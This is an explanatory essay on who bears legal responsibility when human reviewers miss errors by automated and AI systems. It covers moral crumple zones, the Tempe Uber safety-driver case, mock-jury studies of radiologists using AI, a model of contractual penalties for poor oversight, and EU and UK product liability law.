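Lawmakers require human reviewers partly so that someone can be held responsible when a reviewer misses an error and it harms someone. Critics object that reviewers may then take the blame for errors they had no real chance of preventing.

Being held responsible for an error can mean compensating the victim, losing a licence or going to prison, and different parties can face each of these. In England, the hospital usually pays when a doctor it employs is negligent, while the doctor answers to the medical regulator.

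### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operators of automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early headlines blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged and set off the accident.

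Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the public heard about this, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone has investigated it. She studied a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, so her work does not show how often courts blame the wrong person.

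Doctors in Britain worry about becoming a *liability sink*, absorbing liability for an AI system's errors as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer. In its September 2026 report, the National Commission that proposed staged authorisation for medical AI said health professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage, according to Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after a product goes into use, HTN reports.

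Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law, which determines when a manufacturer has to pay. The UK government will publish a timetable for carrying out the recommendations by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). But it has told Parliament that clinicians remain responsible for decisions about patients.

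### The prosecution of the Tempe safety driver

The best-known criminal case against a human supervisor followed the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a prototype Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county.

In March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so nobody outside it knows whether the obstacle was the law or the evidence. Polk also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, and when.

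Local prosecutors then charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the conviction could become a misdemeanour.

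NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the arguments in court. The prosecutor said Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching television. They said a show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by removing the second employee from the car.

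Vasquez could see the road and could have braked, so she was more than a crumple zone. But nobody at Uber was charged for the decisions that made the car so dependent on her. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so they received compensation without a finding of blame.

### The radiologist's dilemma

Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes a warning that clinicians could face a negligence claim for rejecting a correct AI finding or accepting a wrong one, despite having little control over the software.

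Researchers have tested how jurors might react. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The participants were randomly assigned different versions of what the AI had done. The table shows roughly how many sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
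|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had found was therefore much more likely to lose. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection, since the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong generally helped the radiologist.

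In a follow-up by the same group, 282 people considered a case in which the AI had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had looked both before and after. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect the radiologist in court, whether or not it makes the diagnosis more accurate.

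In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Giving the standard dose reduced the doctor's risk of liability when the AI had recommended it, but did not offer similar protection when the AI had recommended an unusual dose.

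These participants read a short description, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury. Many real claims settle before trial, but the results still matter because lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do.

The missed-diagnosis experiments also do not cover unnecessary recalls, which rarely lead to large claims. Suppose the software marks 1,000 mammograms, and ten of them show cancer. A radiologist who recalls every marked woman will never lose a case for dismissing a correct mark, but 990 women will have tests they did not need. A radiologist who fears blame may see this as the safest choice, even though the radiologist's job is to judge which marks matter.

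### Four places to put the responsibility

Who pays for an error affects how people review:

| Who pays | Who gains from careful review | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The professional | The professional, within the time the employer allows | Defensive decisions, such as recalling every marked patient |
| The organisation using the system | The organisation, which hires and trains reviewers | Rules that are easy to defend in court, such as always following the software |
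| The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which can fix a fault for every customer | Reviewers have less reason to check |
| An operator named by law | The operator, if they really control the system | A nominal operator who approves everything |

American healthcare relies mainly on the first approach. Galatzan et al. (2026) observe that accountability there still rests largely on clinicians' licences, even though clinicians may have little practical ability to opt out of using AI. The threat of losing a licence can stop a doctor from signing carelessly, but a doctor who has one minute for a case that needs four still can't review it properly.

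The organisation decides how much time reviewers have. Suppose a hospital's software makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 30% of them if they spend one minute on each case, or 60% if they spend four. The extra three minutes per case add up to 500 hours, which cost €30,000 at €60 an hour. They prevent 60 more errors, and if each error causes €5,000 of harm, that is €300,000 of harm prevented. A hospital that had to pay for all the harm would allow four minutes, while a hospital whose doctors had to pay instead would save €30,000 by refusing. Even a liable hospital would save money by refusing if fewer than one victim in ten obtained compensation.

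Manufacturers can correct an error at its source, but making them solely liable for missed cases would give them a reason to flag more cases. The reviewer would then have to dismiss more flags and, judging by the mock juries, would be blamed for dismissing any that turned out to be right. Some suppliers limit or exclude their responsibility in contracts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026). California, by contrast, sends companies notices of traffic violations by their driverless cars.

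American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over its operation. Elish objects that pilots keep this responsibility even though they now share control with autopilots. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame.

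Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road while an authorised car drives itself, and is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The person becomes responsible again after the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so.

### A model of penalties for poor oversight

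A client who pays a company for human oversight cannot easily tell whether its reviewers do their job well, because a report approved without checking looks just like a carefully checked one. The company could show its confidence by promising to pay if an error gets through. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large that promise must be and whether courts would enforce it. The company, not the individual reviewer, pays the penalty.

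Let *V* be the value of the job, *t* the probability that the client can prove a failure, and *P* the payment. The client recovers the full loss on average only if

*tP* ≥ *V*, that is, *P* ≥ *V*/*t*.

If a job is worth €10,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the company must promise to pay at least €20,000 for a proven failure. If the tool for checking the work uses the same AI model that produced it, the two may make the same mistakes, which makes failures harder to prove. If the client can prove only 40% of failures, the promised payment must rise to €25,000. The payment must also be small enough for the company to make and for a court to enforce.

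The last condition is circular. English courts enforce a penalty larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that a court will recognise capable human oversight as such an interest only if penalties can distinguish good providers from bad ones. But penalties can do that only if clients expect courts to enforce them. Two outcomes can therefore sustain themselves, one in which courts enforce large penalties and one in which they enforce only compensation for the loss. In the model's English example, the tipping point between them is a penalty of about 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough to push penalties below that level, the market would not recover even after they restored the cover.

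Bauer's model makes strong assumptions, including that courts either enforce a penalty in full or cut it to the actual loss, and that every contract sets the highest penalty the law might allow. Its figures are calibrated from legal sources, not estimated from cases. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The model also leaves out tired or defensive reviewers, and a company that passed the penalty on to its staff would recreate the liability sink.

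Better records make failures easier to prove, which lowers the necessary penalty. If the client could prove 90% of failures, a promised penalty of about €11,100 would be enough.

### What remains of EU liability law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make failures easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output, for example when an organisation had failed to monitor the system as instructed. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

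EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after that date. The victim must show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order disclosure of evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A reviewer's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the reviewer's employer under national law.

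The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It would help a patient if defective software missed their cancer, but not someone wrongly refused a loan or banned from a social media platform. That person would have to rely on contract law, national negligence law or the GDPR's right to compensation for unlawful data processing. A patient suing a hospital for poor oversight must still prove fault under national law, without the presumption that the withdrawn proposal would have provided.

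The new directive does not apply in Great Britain. Courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Mondaq. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the Act.

### When blaming the reviewer is fair

Defenders of human review reply that a named person with real authority makes redress possible. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, complain to a regulator or sue a local hospital. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, fears that without such a person, patients would face costly international claims against foreign software developers. According to the MHRA, Henrietta Hughes of the National Commission said patients wanted "clear accountability if things go wrong".

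There is good reason to name someone who must explain a decision, but that person does not have to be the one who pays compensation. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether the driver or the software caused the crash.

Punishing an individual reviewer needs more justification. It is fair only if the reviewer had:

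- authority to reject the output or stop the system, without a manager's permission and without a penalty for disagreeing too often;
- information that could reveal the error, including the original evidence and the system's known weaknesses;
- time for a competent person to examine that evidence, and working conditions in which people can stay attentive.

The reviewer must also have fallen short of what a competent person would have done in the same position. Experiments can help set that standard. If even experts often follow wrong suggestions, as they did in the mammography experiment, a single such mistake is weak evidence of negligence. If most of a hospital's readers miss the same planted error, the hospital should change the process before it disciplines anyone.

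Reviewers who lack time can still be partly responsible. If Cigna's doctors signed denials after 1.2 seconds, they knew they had not read the files and could have refused to sign. Cigna would still be responsible for a process that depended on such signatures. In Tempe, Vasquez had the authority and probably the time to brake, so some blame was fair, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably lose attention.

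Judging these conditions afterwards requires records of what the reviewer saw, how long they had and how many other cases were waiting. A hospital that keeps its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, may be unable to show whether its radiologist had a fair chance of finding a cancer that is diagnosed two years later.
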